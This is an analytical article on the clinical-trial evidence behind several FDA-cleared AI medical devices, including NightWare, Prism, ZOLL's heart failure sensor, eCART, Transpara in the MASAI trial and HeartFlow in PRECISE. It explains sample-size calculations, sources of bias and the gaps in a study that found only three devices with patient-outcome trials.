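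Davenport and Werner then led a randomized trial of 65 veterans whose trauma-related nightmares impaired their sleep. They reported it in *A randomized sham-controlled clinical trial of a novel wearable intervention* (2023). Thirty veterans used the working system for 30 days, and 35 used a sham version. Psychiatric News described plans for a sham app that did not vibrate. Syfrah, a site that copies registry entries, lists Veterans Affairs hospitals in Minneapolis, Cleveland and Charleston among the trial's locations and names Daniel Karlin, a NightWare representative, as study chair.

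Both groups improved significantly in sleep quality, PTSD symptoms and quality of life. The group with the working device improved somewhat more on every measure, but none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, including the difference in the primary outcome.

Without the sham group, the trial would have looked like a success. People often join a trial when their symptoms are at their worst, and many would have improved over the following month anyway. They may also sleep better because they expect to, or because researchers are taking an interest in them. The same effects would have been present in the 20-person study, and its data cannot separate them from the effect of the vibrations.

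Among participants who used the device often, the working version did better than the sham, but the researchers chose this analysis after the trial. Although the trial assigned the versions at random, participants who found the vibrations helpful had a reason to keep wearing the watch, and those disturbed by them had a reason to stop. The frequent users in the two groups may therefore have been different kinds of people, a problem that more data would not fix. *Digital Mental Health* also warns that this analysis cannot support a firm conclusion about cause.

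Science-Based Medicine's *Treating Nightmares with a Smart Watch*, a critical article on the device, gives the number of veterans as 72, but the analysis included 65. The other seven may have dropped out or been ineligible. If so, the analysis did not include everyone who was randomized, although *Digital Mental Health* describes it that way.

The company had planned much larger trials, one with 240 people at the Minneapolis veterans' hospital and a virtual one with 400, according to Psychiatric News. The published trial appears to be the first of these, at about a quarter of the planned size. The second seems to be the remote trial sponsored by NightWare, which enrolled 81 people, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Remote Study of NightWare for PTSD With Nightmares*. The remote trial also used a sham device, and it excluded people with signs of heavy drinking or drug use, known sleepwalkers,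 and anyone who was pregnant or planning a pregnancy. The registry copy at trials.co lists the change in the Pittsburgh score as a main outcome, which would probably count as patient-centered under the August 2026 rules because poor sleep is a symptom that affects daily life.

Two ongoing studies may provide better evidence. The US Department of Veterans Affairs is enrolling veterans in its own study of sleep and blood vessel health, *NightWare and Cardiovascular Health in Veterans With PTSD*. Researchers at the Uniformed Services University are recruiting 30 people for a randomized pilot that compares the device with a form of psychotherapy, according to the trial summary site PlainTrial. A pilot of that size can show whether a larger trial is practical, but it is unlikely to show which treatment works better.

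### How many patients an outcome trial needs

The number of patients a trial needs depends on how common the outcome is and how large a change the investigators hope to detect. They usually accept a 5 percent risk of declaring a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size (the power). For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the approximate number of patients in each group is:

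n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of patients with the outcome in the two groups. The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power.

Suppose that 10 percent of patients with an illness die under usual care and that an AI device lowers this to 8 percent. The top of the formula is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736), or about 1.28, and the bottom is 0.02 squared, or 0.0004. Dividing them gives about 3,200 patients per group, or 6,400 altogether. The bottom has the greatest influence, because halving the difference in death rates roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

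Abulibdeh and colleagues propose trials of 2,000 patients. With 1,000 patients in each group, a trial could reliably detect a fall in the death rate from 10 percent to about 6.6 percent. Preventing a third of deaths would be extraordinary, and a much smaller effect is more realistic for software that only gives a doctor information. If a device lowered the death rate from 10 to 8 percent, a trial of this size would probably miss the benefit.

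They also want these trials to detect differences within subgroups, such as patients of a particular age or ethnicity, which is harder because each subgroup has fewer patients. A subgroup that made up a quarter of the patients would have 250 people in each arm, and its death rate would have to fall from 10 percent to under 4 percent for the trial to detect the difference.

For more common outcomes, 2,000 patients can be enough. If 30 percent of patients usually return to the hospital and the device reduces this by a fifth, to 24 percent, the formula gives about 855 patients per group, or 1,710 in total. The 2,000 figure is a minimum, so a trial of a rarer outcome could enroll more, but a single threshold still suits some devices much better than others.

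The same arithmetic explains why TAILORED-AF could get a clear answer from so few people. Its investigators expected 77 percent of the AI-guided group and 62 percent of the comparison group to stay free of fibrillation. For a 15-point difference in such a common outcome, the formula gives 144 patients per group. The investigators' own method, which accounts for when recurrences happen, gave a total of 292, which they raised to 374 to allow for dropouts. Only two patients died, both from unrelated causes, so the trial could not have shown anything about survival. Even if 10 percent of the comparison group had died, a trial of that size could have reliably detected a reduction only if the death rate in the AI-guided group was about 3 percent or lower.

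For a questionnaire score, the calculation uses the spread of scores instead of the proportion of patients with an event. A trial with groups of 30 and 35, like the one in veterans, has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a treatment of this kind. The trial could have missed a smaller benefit from NightWare. With the 240 participants the company originally planned, it could have detected a difference about half as large.

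## Patient-outcome studies without random assignment

It is unknown whether any of the three devices had a trial without random assignment. Two devices tested without random assignment, Prism and ZOLL's Heart Failure Management System, had main outcomes that fit the August 2026 study's rules. Prism is a brain-training system for PTSD from the Israeli company GrayMatters Health, and ZOLL's system is a wearable sensor. The maker of eCART, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be about to deteriorate, is running a trial with deaths as the main outcome. None of these products is known to meet all three conditions for a candidate.

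| Device | On the FDA's AI list | Trial number in its FDA record | Main outcome of its trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prism | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | PTSD symptoms |
| ZOLL's system | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Hospital readmission for heart failure |
| eCART | Yes | None in the 510(k) summary | Death in hospital |

Neither Prism nor ZOLL's system appears on the FDA's AI list among decisions from late March 2023 to late September 2025, but both could have earlier entries. The unofficial site DeviceClearance lists Prism under the 510(k) number K222101, which means GrayMatters applied in 2022. ZOLL's system already had regulatory approval when its trial results came out in March 2023, according to the medical news site MDedge. ZOLL's system may not count as AI, though, because the company describes doctors acting on a "threshold alert", and software can compare a reading with a threshold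 without machine learning.

Prism's FDA record probably describes its trial. GrayMatters said the FDA cleared the device based on that trial, according to *FDA Clears Neurofeedback Intervention for PTSD* in Psychiatric News. Whether the record includes the trial's number, NCT04891614, is unconfirmed.

eCART is on the list, with a decision date of June 21, 2024, but it is probably not one of the three. Its 510(k) summary contains no NCT number, and its registered trial has a target of 30,000 patients, which would be an odd match for the "modest sample sizes" that Abulibdeh and colleagues describe.

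### How patients can improve without a working device

Everyone in ZOLL's trial wore the sensor, but doctors could see the readings only for patients in the treatment group. Of the 133 control patients for whom ZOLL reports quality of life, 67 had a clinically meaningful improvement anyway. If the trial had included only the treatment group, ZOLL could have credited its sensor with improvements that would have happened without it.

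One reason is natural recovery. The patients had just left the hospital after an episode of heart failure, and many people feel better in the weeks after a crisis as they rest and their drugs take effect.

A chronic illness can seem to improve even when it is not getting better overall, because it has good and bad months. Suppose a trial admits only people who score at least 40 on a symptom scale. Someone whose score moves between 30 and 44, with an average of 37, can join only in a bad month. Their next score will probably be lower whatever treatment they get. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

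Patients' expectations can also affect results, as they may have in both groups of the NightWare trial. Interviewers may score patients more generously if they know the patients are using a new device. Expectation has less influence on whether a patient dies, but it can affect doctors' decisions, such as whether to admit someone to the hospital.

A control group helps with these problems only if its patients resemble the treated ones. If a study compares this year's treated patients with last year's patients, any change in staffing, drugs or the mix of patients could produce a difference in outcomes. Comparing different hospitals has the same weakness.

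### Prism and post-traumatic stress disorder

Prism is meant to teach patients to calm activity linked to the amygdala, a deep brain structure that tends to overreact to reminders of trauma in people with PTSD. EEG, which uses electrodes on the scalp, is cheap but picks up deep activity poorly. Functional MRI can measure amygdala activity but is expensive, and some patients find the scanner frightening. Prism's developers recorded both at once and used machine learning to find a pattern in the EEG that predicts the MRI signal. The software looks for this pattern in a patient's live EEG and plays sounds and images that respond to it. Patients learn by trial and error how to change what they see and hear.

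*Amygdala-derived-EEG-fMRI-pattern neurofeedback* (Fruchter, Goldenthal and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 79 adults at four centers in Israel and one in New York. The trial ran from November 2020 to May 2022. Each patient was supposed to have 15 sessions of about 25 minutes over eight weeks, in addition to their usual treatment. The trial had no control group, and everyone knew that every patient was using the device.

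The main outcome was symptom severity three months after the training ended. Clinicians scored it from 0 to 80 using a structured interview called the CAPS-5. Patients counted as responders if their score had fallen by at least 6 points. The investigators would declare success if the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of responders was entirely above 50 percent.

Of the 66 patients in the main analysis, 44 (67 percent, interval 54 to 78 percent) responded, so the trial met its goal. The average score fell by 13.2 points (interval 10.0 to 16.4).

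The analysis left out 13 people who dropped out during treatment. On the deliberately pessimistic assumption that none of them responded, the rate would have been 44 out of 79, or 56 percent, with an interval from roughly 44 to 67 percent, and the trial would have missed its goal. The result held when the investigators estimated the missing outcomes from patients' other characteristics, but people who leave a trial often do worse than those who stay. One patient stopped early after going into a psychiatric hospital with suicidal thoughts and worsening depression, which the investigators judged unrelated to the device.

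The 6-point threshold is also lenient. Fruchter and colleagues cite research that measurement error could plausibly explain any change of less than 13 points in one person's score. If 13 points is the usual 95 percent limit, about 18 percent of patients whose condition hadn't changed would still appear to improve by 6 points or more. Measurement error therefore can't explain most of the responses, but it inflates the response rate. Exactly half of the patients improved by at least 13 points.

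Natural recovery is a weaker explanation here than in many PTSD trials, because it happens mostly in the first two years after a trauma and these patients' traumas were ten years old on average. The investigators also required at least a month of standard treatment before the training, so fewer patients should have been responding to a treatment they had just begun. Regression to the mean could still have contributed.

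The trial did little to control for patients' expectations. Patients came in about twice a week for two months to use a new technology, and the attention alone may have helped some of them. On a questionnaire that patients filled in, 52 percent improved by the 10 points that counted as a response, with an interval from 39 to 64 percent. This result was less favorable than the one from the clinicians' interviews, although the two thresholds are not strictly comparable.

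Exceeding 50 percent also doesn't show that Prism works better than usual care, because nobody measured how many similar patients responded without it. Fruchter and colleagues cite an earlier randomized study of the same technology, in which scores fell by more than 10 points with the training and by 1 point in the control group. The earlier study is better evidence that the training works than anything in the larger trial, but its title calls it a proof of concept.

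At the three-month follow-up, 16 of 18 patients in New York had responded, compared with 28 of 48 in Israel. The kind of trauma seems to explain most of the gap. None of the New York patients had combat trauma, while 29 of the patients in Israel did. Among those 29, the number of responders fell from 18 at the end of training to 13 three months later. Of the 19 patients in Israel with other kinds of trauma, 15 responded, fairly close to the New York rate.

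Fruchter and colleagues suggest that rocket and terror attacks on Israel during the follow-up made some patients' symptoms worse. Another possible explanation is that the benefit of the training fades faster after combat trauma. A control group in the same cities would have lived through the same attacks, so the investigators could have told these explanations apart. The overall rate of 67 percent also depends heavily on the mix of patients they recruited. It would have been about 45 percent with only the combat patients and 84 percent with only the others.

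GrayMatters sponsored the trial, according to Veeva's *The PRISM Pilot Trial for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, a copy of the registry entry. The company also paid the statistician and gave research support to two of the investigators. An author who helped draft the paper advises GrayMatters on reimbursement, and the paper ends with a call for insurers to consider covering this kind of therapy.

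The investigators acknowledge that the lack of a sham group is their main limitation, but they argue that a sham could make the real device look better than it is. Patients whose efforts never change what they see may lose motivation and do worse than they would have with no device. This concern is reasonable, and a third group receiving only usual care would help address it.

A larger, randomized trial of Prism could settle more of this. It plans to enroll 250 veterans and civilians at six US sites and test Prism as an addition to usual care, according to FindATrial's *Prism EEG neurofeedback training for PTSD*. A nonprofit foundation in Atlanta leads the trial, and GrayMatters is a collaborator. Decentrialz's *A Study of a Novel EEG Neurofeedback System for PTSD Treatment* listed it as still recruiting in April 2026.

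### ZOLL's heart failure sensor and hospital readmissions

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs, and fluid can build up in the lungs. ZOLL's sensor sends low-power radio waves into the chest to estimate how much fluid is there, and also tracks heart rate and breathing. If the fluid rises, a doctor can adjust the patient's drugs before the patient needs to be hospitalized.

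*Impact of a Novel Wearable Sensor on Heart Failure Rehospitalization* (Boehmer, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes BMAD, a trial of the sensor in 522 patients at 93 sites. All the patients had left the hospital within the previous ten days, and they wore the sensor for up to 90 days. The American College of Cardiology's *BMAD Trial* (2023) lists 257 patients in the control group and 265 in the treatment group. The main analysis covered 245 of the control patients and 249 of the treatment patients.

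The main outcome was the time until a patient's first hospital stay for heart failure, which would count as patient-centered under the August 2026 rules. The treatment group had a 38 percent lower rate of such stays (hazard ratio 0.62, P = 0.03). The hazard ratio and P value imply a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.40 to 0.96, so the true reduction could be as large as 60 percent or as small as about 4 percent.

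ZOLL's account of the trial, *Clinical Outcomes*, reports an absolute reduction of 7 percentage points, so about 14 patients would need monitoring to prevent one readmission. Altogether, 82 patients had a heart failure readmission. Those figures imply about 49 in the control group (20 percent) and 33 in the treatment group (13 percent). With numbers this small, a few more readmissions in the treatment group would have left a difference that chance could explain.

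BMAD controlled for natural recovery and regression to the mean much better than the Prism trial did. Both groups had just been in the hospital, so they should have recovered at similar rates. Both also wore the device and got weekly calls from staff, so attention alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The control patients and their doctors could not see the readings.

The weakness is that the investigators did not randomize patients and filled the control group first. Patients who joined later may have had better drugs, or doctors who had become more skilled at managing heart failure after months in the trial. Hospitals may also have become less willing to admit people. Any of these changes would have favored the sensor, and statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences.

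Doctors in the treatment group also knew the sensor readings when they decided what to do about a breathless patient. A reassuring reading could have persuaded some of them to send the patient home, sparing the patient an unnecessary stay if the decision was right. But a patient wrongly sent home would also count as a success unless they came back later. ZOLL partly addresses this concern with a supplementary analysis that combined survival, hospital stays and urgent care visits and also found a 38 percent reduction.

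Boehmer and colleagues counted 276 hospital stays within 90 days and judged 108 of them to be related to heart failure. The other 168 presumably matter to patients too, but the trial's main result doesn't show whether monitoring reduced hospital stays overall.

Quality of life improved in both groups, by an average of 12 points more in the treatment group. ZOLL says "nearly 70%" of treated patients had a meaningful improvement. Its own counts are 90 of 137, or 66 percent, compared with 50 percent of the control group. Those counts cover only a little over half of each group and would leave out patients who had died or were too ill to answer. Treated patients may also have rated their health more highly because they knew doctors were watching their readings.

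The company also reports 29 percent fewer readmissions after one year, citing a 2025 conference abstract. Only about 70 percent of each group (168 control patients and 176 treated patients) stayed in the trial beyond 90 days, so the loss of patients could have affected this result more than the main one.

ZOLL paid for the trial, and Boehmer has financial ties to the company. MDedge quoted Biykem Bozkurt, a cardiologist at Baylor College of Medicine, who called for a larger, randomized study. She also wanted to see the sensor compared with other ways of monitoring heart failure.

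### eCART and deaths in the hospital

Hospitals can install warning software on every ward at once and compare deaths before and after, which lets them study far more patients than most device trials do. In *Multicenter Impact of a Real Time Early Warning System on Mortality*, Edelson, Rhodes and colleagues did this with eCART at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system, using data from January 2023 to September 2025.

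eCART combines vital signs, laboratory results and demographic data from a patient's electronic record into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a greater risk that the patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. According to Innolitics' *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite*, which reproduces the FDA documents, the company tested the software prospectively on 205,946 hospital stays. It had an area under the curve of 0.83 for deterioration and 0.91 for death. At the lower of its two warning thresholds, a score of 93, about 9 percent of the readings that set off a warning came before a deterioration within a day. All of this evidence was about how well eCART predicts trouble.

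Yale New Haven's hospitals introduced eCART together with standard instructions for how nurses and rapid response teams should respond to a high score, and they gave each ward regular feedback on how well it followed those instructions. The health system had already tried two other warning scores, which drew complaints about too many alarms and did not demonstrably improve outcomes. If eCART worked better than those scores, the instructions and feedback might have contributed as much as the algorithm.

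The investigators compared the 12 months before launch at each hospital with the 12 months after, leaving out the first three months of use. Their main outcome was death in the hospital among patients whose score stayed at 93 or higher for at least an hour. The death rate in this group fell from 12.1 to 10.3 percent, a relative reduction of 15 percent (95 percent interval, 9 to 20 percent). The investigators calculated that 270 fewer patients died.

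That number depends on the high-scoring patients being equally ill in both years, and they may not have been. The share of all patients with high scores rose from 15.6 to 17.5 percent. If the extra patients were only mildly ill, they would have lowered the group's death rate without anyone's life being saved. Nurses could have raised the share by checking patients more often, because eCART calculates a new score whenever someone records a vital sign.

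Looking at all patients avoids this problem. Among those who never had a sustained high score, the death rate rose slightly, from 0.18 to 0.22 percent. For the two groups combined, the death rate was about 2.04 percent before the launch and 1.98 percent after. That is about 50 fewer deaths than expected at the earlier rate, rather than 270, and chance could easily explain a difference of that size.

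The package may still have saved lives. More patients may have had high scores because the hospitals were admitting sicker people, in which case the overall death rate would have been expected to rise, but it held steady. Patients in the two years were demographically similar, but age and sex are poor measures of how ill someone is.

A summary of the investigators' conference poster gives a much larger effect, with a 42 percent fall in deaths among high-scoring patients and 677 fewer deaths. The two sets of figures may come from different adjustments for severity of illness, but a result that changes this much with the method needs a full published paper. According to the summary, deaths were also lower where staff followed the instructions more closely. This could reflect a real benefit, but well-staffed wards may both follow instructions better and have fewer deaths for other reasons.

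Dana Edelson, one of the investigators, co-founded AgileMD, the company that makes eCART. She chairs the company's registered trial, NCT05893420, which has a stronger design. According to Syfrah, some hospitals will use eCART while it runs silently at others, and the investigators will compare how deaths change in each group. If deaths fell from 12 to 10 percent with the software and from 12 to 11 percent without it, they would attribute a drop of one percentage point to the software instead of two. This comparison accounts for trends that affect all the hospitals equally, but not for changes at only some of them, such as a new intensive care unit. Yale New Haven is one of the three listed sites, and the trial is due to finish on December 31, 2026.

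Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead when the mix of patients changes. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, described a study of 23,132 patients at 11 hospitals that began sending automatic alerts to rapid response teams' phones. The death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent, a 24 percent reduction in the odds of death. After the investigators adjusted for patients' risk, the reduction was 18 percent, so differences between the patients seem to account for about a quarter of the apparent benefit. The alerts came from the Epic Deterioration Index, which is very unlikely to be one of the 1,357 devices because there is no sign that the FDA has authorized it.

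Research on older warning scores also gives reason for caution. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of earlier reviews, found mixed evidence on whether such scores reduce deaths. One meta-analysis found fewer unexpected deaths after hospitals introduced them, but most of the studies it included were not randomized, and their methods varied widely.

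## Outcome trials the study's method could miss

The count of three comes from one search that could easily miss large trials. MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography, tested FDA-cleared software and is registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, but it is almost certainly not among the 34 linked trials. PRECISE, a trial of chest pain testing that used HeartFlow's software, may also be missing. Adding them might not raise the count, because neither trial's main outcome neatly fits the August 2026 study's definition.

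| | MASAI | PRECISE |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Transpara 1.7 | HeartFlow's FFR-CT |
| FDA status | Cleared June 2021 | Authorized since November 2014 |
| Participants | 105,934 | 2,103 |
| Main outcome | Breast cancers diagnosed between screening rounds | Death, heart attack, or a catheterization that found no serious blockage |
| Patient-centered under the study's rules | Doubtful | In part |
| Among the 34 linked trials | Almost certainly not | Unknown |

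### Why the search misses later trials

The study took its NCT numbers from 510(k) summaries, each of which describes the evidence a company submitted for one clearance. If a trial starts a year later, its number won't be in that summary. The number can appear in the FDA's records only if the company seeks another clearance and cites the trial, as Volta did with TAILORED-AF. Most companies don't need to cite an outcome trial when they update a product.

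The study's search was more likely to miss outcome trials than accuracy trials. A company usually tests accuracy before clearance because it needs the results for its application. Investigators often have to use the software in routine care for months or years to find out whether patients do better, which is much easier once it is on the market. Universities and hospitals can also run these trials without the company. The search was therefore best at finding trials with surrogate endpoints, and their share of the trials it found, 28 of 34, is probably higher than their share of the wider research.

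Even a trial that finished before clearance may be absent from the FDA's summary. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the summaries for 691 devices and found that nearly half did not describe a study design. A summary that leaves out the design is unlikely to give a registration number. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,105 summaries for evidence of qualities such as fairness and robustness. It cautions that when a summary contains no such evidence, the company may have lacked it or may not have made it public.

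The study's PubMed search could add a trial to the count only if it had a linked NCT number, and it was also poorly suited to finding MASAI and PRECISE. The abstract of MASAI's final report contains none of the search's five outcome terms and doesn't mention Transpara or its maker, ScreenPoint Medical. The PRECISE abstract uses "death" rather than "mortality" and "FFR-CT" rather than "HeartFlow".

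### MASAI and breast cancer screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each examination without AI.

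*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results on January 31, 2026. The investigators randomized 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. They excluded 19 from the analysis, leaving 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the comparison group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

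The primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to be more aggressive than other breast cancers, and their frequency is a central measure of how well screening works, according to the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

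MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse than standard reading. The investigators set the limit at an interval cancer rate 20 percent higher than with standard reading. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the comparison group (1.76 per 1,000), a ratio of 0.88 with a 95 percent interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of that interval corresponds to a rate about 18 percent higher with AI, just inside the limit.

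The same interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", accurately describes the counts, but chance could explain the difference. The investigators say the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, also calls the reduction nonsignificant.

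The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of a more aggressive type (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these figures as descriptive only. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that chance could explain even the largest difference.

The evidence that AI helped radiologists find cancer is much stronger. With AI, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and the radiologists' reading workload was 44 percent lower. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups.

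Those figures also show why finding more cancers isn't enough to establish a benefit. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the interval cancer rate was only about 0.2 per 1,000 lower, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some would have appeared later, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. The European panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding out whether fewer women die would take much longer than two years.

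A strict reviewer would probably have put MASAI with the surrogate trials. Its full title calls it a "screening-accuracy trial", and the August 2026 rules class accuracy as a surrogate. Screening also mostly changes when doctors find a cancer, not whether a woman has one, so a woman whose cancer moves from the interval group to the screen-detected group benefits only if earlier treatment helps her. But an interval cancer is a serious illness, and another reviewer could reasonably count it as major morbidity under the rules.

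The device belongs on the study's list. The FDA cleared Transpara 1.7.0 on June 2, 2021, seven weeks after the first woman joined the MASAI trial, and had cleared earlier versions starting in November 2018. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a comparison using Norwegian screening data, confirms that the trial used version 1.7.

The strongest sign that Abulibdeh and colleagues did not link MASAI is in their table of trial characteristics. None of the 34 linked trials ran in a single country outside the United States, whereas MASAI ran only in Sweden. Companies sponsored nearly all of the linked trials, but the Swedish Cancer Society and Swedish public bodies funded MASAI. MASAI certainly isn't one of the three, because those were modest in size and it included more than 100,000 women.

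The researchers knew about MASAI, since their introduction cites its 2023 interim report as an example of AI helping radiologists read mammograms. That report covered the first 80,033 women and had no results on interval cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says the interim analysis found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The timing of the final results, which came out after the study's December 2025 cutoff, doesn't explain MASAI's omission, because a trial did not need results to be included.

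### PRECISE and chest pain

Chest pain can be a sign of narrowed heart arteries. Doctors often begin with a stress test, and if the result worries them, they may order a catheterization, in which they thread a thin tube into the arteries to look for blockages. Many of these patients turn out to have no serious blockage. HeartFlow's software is meant to reduce the number of these catheterizations. It builds a three-dimensional model of the arteries from a CT scan and simulates blood flow through them, which shows whether a narrowing is likely to matter. The result is called FFR-CT.

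PRECISE compared two ways of investigating new, stable chest pain. Between December 2018 and May 2021, investigators randomized 2,103 patients at 65 sites in North America and Europe (Douglas, Nanna and colleagues, 2023, *Comparison of an Initial Risk-Based Testing Strategy vs Usual Testing*). In the "precision strategy" group, patients with a very low risk score had no test at first. The others had a CT scan, and doctors added FFR-CT if the scan showed an artery narrowed by 30 to 90 percent. In the usual-testing group, doctors chose the first test, most often a stress test.

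The primary endpoint combined three events within a year: death, a nonfatal heart attack, and a catheterization that found no obstructive disease.

| Patients with the event | Precision strategy (1,057) | Usual testing (1,046) | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 44 | 118 | 0.35 (0.25 to 0.50) |
| Catheterization without obstructive disease | 27 | 107 | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.36) |
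| Death | 5 | 7 | 0.71 (0.23 to 2.23) |
| Nonfatal heart attack | 13 | 5 | 2.65 (0.96 to 7.36) |

Nearly all of the precision strategy's large apparent gain in the first row comes from the second row. Deaths and heart attacks together were slightly more common with the precision strategy (18 patients against 12), though chance could explain that. Douglas and colleagues argue that the strategy probably did not cause the extra heart attacks, because several happened during procedures or were of a type with uncertain significance, and the gap narrowed when the investigators used another definition. They also acknowledge that the comparison is inconclusive. Reliably detecting a real difference this small would take about 6,000 patients per group, by the formula in the section on randomized trials.

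The investigators also calculated a "win ratio", which compares pairs of patients first on death, then on heart attack, and only then on catheterization. It favored the precision strategy by 2.81 to 1. About 98 percent of patients neither died nor had a heart attack, so catheterization rather than survival decided most of the comparisons that had a winner.

Symptoms were no better in the precision group after a year, when about 16 percent of each group had frequent chest pain. More patients in the precision group had a procedure to open or bypass an artery (97 against 54), and more were taking cholesterol-lowering drugs (50 percent against 42 percent). The drugs could prevent heart attacks later, but a one-year trial would mostly miss that benefit.

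Only 323 of the 1,057 patients in the precision group had a successful FFR-CT analysis. The strategy also included the risk score, the delayed testing and the CT scan itself, and Douglas and colleagues say the trial cannot separate the effects of these parts. HeartFlow's *Discovering PRECISE-ly what our patients need* presents the trial as evidence for a pathway "centered on coronary CTA [the CT scan] + FFRCT". The trial supports the pathway's efficiency but provides little evidence of how much the software added.

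The August 2026 study's rules do not cover how to classify an endpoint like this one. Death and heart attack are patient-centered outcomes. A catheterization that finds nothing is closer to a process measure, although it is invasive, it carries some risk, and most patients would rather avoid it. Of the 162 patients who had a primary event, 134 had such a catheterization. However, the study classified trials by what they set out to measure, not by what drove the result, so a reviewer who saw deaths and heart attacks in the registry entry would probably have called the endpoint patient-centered.

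HeartFlow's software was on the market well before the trial. Innolitics reproduces a De Novo grant for it dated November 26, 2014. The FDA's AI list omits that grant, and its earliest HeartFlow entry is from January 2016, so the list is incomplete even for a well-known product.

It is unclear whether the researchers linked PRECISE to any of HeartFlow's entries. The FDA cleared one version on October 14, 2022, more than a year after the last patient joined the trial, and its database record for that version shows no trial number. The summary attached to that record could still mention the trial, as could the record for a version from July 2025. If PRECISE is among the 34, HeartFlow's software could be one of the three devices, but the trial's size makes this unlikely. It had 2,103 patients, more than the 2,000 that Abulibdeh and colleagues recommend for future outcome trials, so they would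 probably not have described it as modest.

### The three devices in an earlier review

In their review, Lin and colleagues read 691 FDA decision summaries for devices authorized between September 1995 and July 27, 2023, and also found three (0.4 percent) that reported patient outcomes. The matching count does not by itself confirm the August 2026 figure or show that the devices are the same.

Unlike the August 2026 study, Lin and colleagues counted any patient outcome in a summary, even if it wasn't a trial's primary endpoint or the trial wasn't registered. Their examples of patient outcomes are "vital signs and overall survival", but the August 2026 study would normally class vital signs, such as blood pressure, as surrogates because they are physiological readings. A device could therefore be among Lin and colleagues' three and fail the later study's test. A device could also pass that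 test without being among the three, most obviously a product like the AF-Xplorer, which the FDA cleared in 2025.

Lin and colleagues' count of three devices with patient outcomes depends on a narrow category. When they compared older and newer devices, they found "clinical" outcomes in the summaries of 33 devices. That group must include more than the three with patient outcomes and the five with measures of efficiency, such as time to treatment. Their full dataset is online, so a reader could check their three devices against the August 2026 supplement.

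The review is more useful for showing how much published research the later study missed. Lin and colleagues searched two literature databases for each device, using its name, its manufacturer and the institutions involved, and found peer-reviewed papers on 272 of the 691 devices. Twenty-four devices had ten or more papers. Abulibdeh and colleagues found publications for only 12 devices on a list almost twice as long, because they looked only for papers that carried the NCT number of a linked trial. Most of the papers on the 272 devices may well be about accuracy, and Lin and colleagues did not report how many measured patient outcomes.

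### The authors' defense

Abulibdeh and colleagues say they deliberately chose a registry-based method to assess how open companies are about their trials. There is a good argument for using registries, since a company that registers a trial has to name its main outcome publicly, which makes it harder to switch to a more favorable one later or to bury a disappointing result. The researchers accept that the FDA may hold evidence that isn't public, and that a lack of published evidence does not prove poor oversight. But they object that doctors and patients cannot judge evidence they can't see.

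The August 2026 study acknowledges that it may have undercounted outcome trials because of unread summaries, unregistered studies, and studies that companies may have done but never disclosed.

None of this quite covers MASAI, which is registered and has results published in a leading medical journal. It is missing from the count because the FDA's pages apparently don't link to it. The article also claims more than its method can show. It refers to "1,323 devices with no registered trials at all", when the researchers know only that they found no link to one. Similarly, "only three have been evaluated" should be "we found three".

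If the researchers classified the endpoints correctly, three is a minimum. The true number could be several times higher and still be a very small share of the 1,357 devices. The search would have to have missed 65 devices with outcome trials for the share to reach 5 percent. MASAI and PRECISE together could add anywhere from none to about ten, depending on which endpoints count and how many versions of each product are included. The FDA's list has at least four entries for Transpara and six for HeartFlow.

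Applying one version's trial results to another is not always justified. In the Norwegian comparison, Transpara's version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1 percent for the version used in MASAI. Both versions gave that score to about 45 percent of interval cancers. The newer version would send different women to a second reader, so MASAI's results might not be the same with it. Abulibdeh and colleagues say one reason companies avoid long trials is that the software may be out of date by the time the results arrive.

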